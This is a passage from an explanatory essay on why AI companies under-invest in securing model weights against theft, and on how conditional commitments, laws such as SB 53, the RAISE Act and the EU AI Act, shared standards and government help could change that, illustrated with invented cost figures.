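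A company bears the loss when someone steals its secrets, so it has a strong motive to protect itself if the loss is large enough. With these figures, the lab would choose strict security on its own if that prevented more than $300 million a year of its losses, enough to cover both the lost output and the lost customers. If it prevented less than $100 million, strict security would not be worthwhile even if both companies adopted it. Between those two amounts, strict security would be worthwhile if both companies adopted it, but competition discourages the lab from adopting it alone.

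The example lab is in that range today. It expects to lose $169 million a year from leaks of the method and $80 million from leaks of the weights, so even perfect protection would save only $249 million a year. If the yearly chance of losing the weights rose from 4 percent to 13.5 percent, as in the earlier example of a growing threat, its total expected loss would be $439 million a year, and the lab would have reason to guard strictly regardless of what its rival did.

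Companies have no competitive reason to avoid security measures that hardly slow anyone down. Using security keys, for example, won't drive customers away. But the strict compartments and isolated networks at the top of RAND's security scale could delay a product by months, which gives companies a competitive reason to avoid them.

A company may also have less reason to prevent theft than the full loss suggests. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company's reputation does not suffer. A thief with the company's model weights may also take customers from the company's rivals, and the company has no commercial reason to prevent that part of the damage.

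Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone. That fits the view that its own losses are enough of a motive, but Amodei also hopes to influence competitors. Johnson quotes him saying Anthropic wants to show that responsible practices are possible and use "market-like forces" to spread them. If customers or talented researchers prefer a careful company, it loses less than $200 million by slowing down alone, and may even gain.

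Companies can also make their promises depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that every competitor with research-automating models can show it has contained catastrophic risk. It would delay development until it caught up. If both companies in the table made a credible promise of this kind, the lab would have to choose between both being strict and both being light, because it could no longer gain by guarding lightly while its rival was strict.

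Such promises require each company to know how well the others guard their secrets, but a company that published its defences in detail would help attackers. Outside evaluators could inspect the defences privately. Anthropic has given employee-like access to METR, to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and to the consulting firm Accenture. But each evaluator could also leak secrets, so checking security at this depth slightly weakens it.

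### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised transfer or modification, though the company can leave out details to protect trade secrets or its own security. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company with modest defences complies if it describes them accurately and maintains them.

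SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that only costs the company money does not count on that ground.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 does. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, less time than SB 53 allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Neither law specifies a security level that companies must reach.

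The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to name the kinds of attackers they aim to stop, including insiders.

Laws that make companies keep their published promises may lead cautious lawyers to advise against ambitious public goals. A company that promises SL4 but achieves only SL3 may face a penalty that it would have avoided by promising SL3. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public aims, not hard commitments, and addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate documents.

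### Who would pay for stronger security

A legal minimum for security at all AI companies would address the competition problem most directly. In the example, a company gains $150 million a year by guarding lightly instead of strictly, whatever its rival does. A penalty would have to cost the company more than that on average to change its choice, so a single $1 million fine would do little. The power to block a model's release would be a stronger deterrent.

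Anthropic has proposed rules of this kind in a federal framework that includes security requirements for weights and infrastructure, penalties for false statements, and authority to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei also favours mandatory pauses in training when safeguards are not ready. Since every US developer would have to pause under the same conditions, a careful company would lose less ground to its domestic rivals.

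A legal minimum for security would first reduce the companies' output and increase their spending, and they would probably pass some of the burden on to customers. It would burden small developers most, because a secure building costs much the same whether 100 people use it or 1,000. It could also entrench the largest companies, which have an interest in rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Applying the requirements only above a certain level of spending or model ability would reduce that problem.

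Companies can spend less on security by sharing standards than by working separately. If five companies each needed a security tool that cost a hypothetical $200 million to develop, building it once would save $800 million. The SL5 Task Force brings together about 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government to work on common designs. But a voluntary standard mainly reduces the cost of security, and each company can still choose weak protection. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down could also face problems under competition law.

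Governments could pay for some of the research, since every developer would benefit. Brundage suggests public funding for confidential computing, tax credits for chip makers that develop it sooner, and free software that lets staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy its weights. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost, which is easier to justify for protection against foreign states than against business rivals. Chip makers might also have developed some of these products without a subsidy.

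Governments can also provide help that companies can't buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that companies might not be able to achieve some SL4 and SL5 measures without government involvement. An intelligence service can check whether a job candidate has links to a foreign state, and government specialists know how to build and accredit rooms that resist eavesdropping. Both take time to arrange, so the researchers advise companies that may need them to start planning years ahead.

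If the state paid for government vetting, the checks would cost the example lab little, but the lab would still lose productivity by having to keep uncleared researchers away from its most sensitive work. If 300 of its 1,000 researchers could not get clearance and each became 20 percent less productive as a result, the lab would lose $60 million a year in researchers' time alone. These numbers are also invented. The excluded researchers would lose opportunities too.

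None of these remedies would bind a foreign competitor. According to Mathur, Amodei says US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If US security rules slowed every American developer by 10 percent and Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month lead would last about five years. But the rules would also make theft harder, so they could lengthen the lead if theft is an important part of how Chinese companies keep up.
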